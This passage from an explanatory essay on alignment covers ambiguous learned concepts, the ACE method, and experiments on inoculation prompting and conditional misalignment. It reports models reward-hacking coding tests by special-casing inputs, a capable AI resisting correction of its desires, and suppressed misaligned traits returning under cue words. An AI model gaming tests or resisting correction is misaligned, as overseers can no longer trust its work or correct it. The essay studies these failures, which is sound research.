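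But the designers have to identify the variable first. Byrnes describes the contents of a learned world-model as entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Suppose the robot's world-model has a million variables and the designers test each one in 30 situations, half with a smile and half without. A variable that switched on and off at random would have a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of matching the presence or absence of a smile in all 30, so fewer than one in a thousand such searches would turn up any false match. Unrelated variables are therefore easy to rule out.

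However, the variables for "smile shape", "friendly face" and "Alice is pleased" agree with "smile" nearly everywhere rather than switching on and off at random, so the designers can separate them only with situations they think to try. A finite list of tests leaves rival concepts, just as a finite reward record does. If the robot has no separate variable for Alice's pleasure, no search will find one.

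Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this approach since 2023, mainly because a concept can shift after someone has set its value. One response, which he associates with the researcher Jeremy Gillen, is to look for a concept precise enough not to shift. Byrnes considers this "not obviously doomed", but knows of no suitable concept. The concept would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help to protect society from other, uncontrolled AIs. He expects a failure here to be blatant, although he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

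A mistake could also be hard to undo. Byrnes assumes by default that a capable AI will try to stop its desires from changing, so if the designers had marked "smile shape" by mistake, the robot would have a reason to resist the correction.

### Asking which candidate is right

A learner could keep several of the concepts that fit its training, rather than settle on one, and find out which its designers meant. One method that takes this approach, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), was tested on pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. An ordinary network would probably learn the colour of the bar and ignore the face, because colour is much simpler to detect than expression. ACE recovered one way of sorting the pictures by expression and another by colour.

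The developers also applied ACE to CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end ran past it when it was moved. Their agent explored levels with the coin in other places, without rewards, and found that both "get the coin" and "go right" fitted its training. It could then pursue both goals, or show a person two pictures, one scoring highly under each goal, and ask which was better. The agent that pursued both goals beat a simple right-moving baseline by twice as much as an ordinary agent did, and the agent that received a single answer beat it by more than four times as much.

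One answer was enough because there were only two candidates. To choose among *n* candidates with yes/no questions, a learner needs at least log₂ *n* answers in the worst case. Alice's robot had ten rival concepts in its table, so four well-chosen questions could identify the right one. The 4,096 rules that fitted the four-feature record would take 12 questions, and the robot with 20 features and 10,000 known situations would need more than a million. Asking therefore works only once something else has reduced the candidates to a short list, and it can't help if the concept the designers want isn't on that list.

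The learner must also be able to find or describe a situation in which one candidate concept applies and another doesn't. A face with the wrong-coloured bar under it separates expression from colour, but no picture shows Alice without a stage of Alice. A photograph of a smiling woman also looks like a photograph of a convincing portrait of her, so if the robot asked Alice to choose between them, it couldn't learn from her answer whether the person mattered.

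Words can make that distinction, as Yudkowsky points out about the AI that has to put strawberries on a pedestal. If the AI pressed the button as an experiment, the result would mislead it, but if it asked its designers, they could tell it that they meant strawberries.

For this to work, the robot has to treat the answer as information about what the earlier rewards were for. If it treats Alice's "yes" as one more reward, "whatever Alice says yes to" becomes another rival concept, and the robot may learn to ask questions that get a yes. The robot also has to know what Alice means by "smile". A robot that has learned language from human conversation will have far more evidence of what she means than one that has only received a 1 or a 0. But it gets that evidence from its other learning and only uses it to interpret her answer.

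### The same examples with different instructions

Much of the training that language models receive already comes with text that affects what they learn from it. Several experiments have changed that text while keeping the training examples the same. Most used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about rewards. But they test whether the same set of approved answers can teach different things.

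In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave the model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass that test was to write code that treated its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. With a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers then discarded all the hacks, removed the prompt from the 146 honest solutions that remained, and trained the model on these solutions and the reasoning that had led to them.

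The trained model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every solution it had learned from was honest. Hacking decreased when the researchers left the original prompt in place during training. The reasoning in the training examples is a likely cause of the increase. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. So training reinforced thoughts about hacking along with the right answers. This resembles Byrnes's rule that credit goes to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives.

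Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the honest answers to check whether the answers carried a hidden trace of the prompt that only the same model would pick up. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a great deal to begin with. In every case, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so a trace specific to one model can't explain the whole effect. The researchers didn't train on answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

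Adding an instruction can have the opposite effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Because the two traits always appeared together, nothing in the answers favoured learning one without the other. The researchers then added a prompt to the training examples and removed it for testing.

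| Prompt during training | Spanish at test time | Capitals at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

A sentence in the prompt thus determined which of two inseparable traits carried over. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes one trait unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. If we simplify the output to a yes/no choice, a training example changes the score for the choice it shows in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that choice. If the model would answer in Spanish 1 percent of the time without the prompt and 90 percent of the time with it, the prompt reduces the initial push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.1. This resembles the blocking effect in animals.

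If that is right, prompts should work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted trait before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured this in several settings in *Inoculation Prompting* and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The strongest came from restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. They told the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, then tested it on reviews where the pattern was reversed. The best prompt restored most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Prompts that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse.

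### A note for the robot

The designers could try something similar with the drawings that set off the robot's detector. Suppose they show the robot a note beforehand, saying that the detector is about to respond to a drawing. If we consider only the weights for a smile, the detector and the note, the record then requires that

*w*ₛ + *w*ᴅ = 1 for real smiles, and *w*ᴅ + *w*ɴ = 1 for drawings with a note.

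Unlike drawings without a note, this leaves many solutions, and gradient descent goes to the one closest to where the weights started.

| Training | Smile | Detector | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings appear without a note | 0 | 1 | none |
| With a note, all weights starting at 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| With a note that starts at 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The note protects the smile, and does so better if the robot already expects a reward when it sees a note. This matches what Wichers and colleagues found about prompts. But the designers have to know about a drawing before they can write a note about it, a limitation Wichers and colleagues also acknowledge. The robot has also come to value the note itself. In both of the last two rows, a drawing with a note scores 1, the same as a real smile, so the robot might learn to write notes.

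The wording of the prompt also matters. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Some prompts fail to bring out the unwanted trait at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with prompts for harmful behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The researchers tried ten rephrasings before choosing one that told the model to play a villainous adviser.

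### What the model learns about the instruction

In the toy example, the unwanted value survived in the note. Language models can also retain a suppressed trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models whose fine-tuning would normally lead them to identify as Hitler. The researchers trained some of them with a prompt asking for an answer that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given. Without the prompt, none of these models identified as Hitler, but with it, the rate was 90 percent. In models trained with a different prompt, the rate of other misaligned answers fell only from 11 to 6 percent, and some harmless-looking prompts raised it again.

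The instruction therefore teaches the model a condition for showing the trait rather than removing it, and more than one condition fits the training. The model may have learned to show the trait when a prompt requests it, when certain words appear, or whenever there is a prompt of the kind it saw in training. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt during training can stop a trait from appearing without that prompt. Some of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore have nothing to do with what the prompts mean, though varying their wording reduces this problem. The effect of arbitrary prompts can't explain all of that success, because Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless prompt and a closely worded placebo on models trained to write insecure code, and neither prevented the wider bad behaviour that such training causes.

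*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested the condition more directly. The researchers taught a model a made-up word for a quarantined environment and used the word in the training prompts. They then measured misaligned behaviour with and without such cues.

| Cue at test time | Misalignment on familiar kinds of test | Misalignment on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
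| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The negated prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. A model that understood the instruction as intended would have behaved well when told it was not in quarantine. This model seems to have learned something closer to "the word 'quarantine' is present".

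People can't easily predict which prompts a model will treat as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested ways to predict which prompts would bring back a suppressed behaviour. Similarity between the internal states that the prompts produced in the model was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning, for two behaviours and two model sizes. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that similarity in the model's internal states determines which prompts an instruction affects, much as Quine thought a child's sense of similarity determines which things the child applies a word to.

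Designers can use negative examples to narrow the condition under which a model learns to show a trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attached the inoculation prompt only to examples that showed the unwanted trait. The clean examples got a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of negation, in roughly equal shares. Because prompts that deny the trait are paired with clean answers, the rule "show the trait whenever the prompt mentions it" no longer fits the training data. The clean prompts separate the intended condition from the rival conditions that the designers anticipated.
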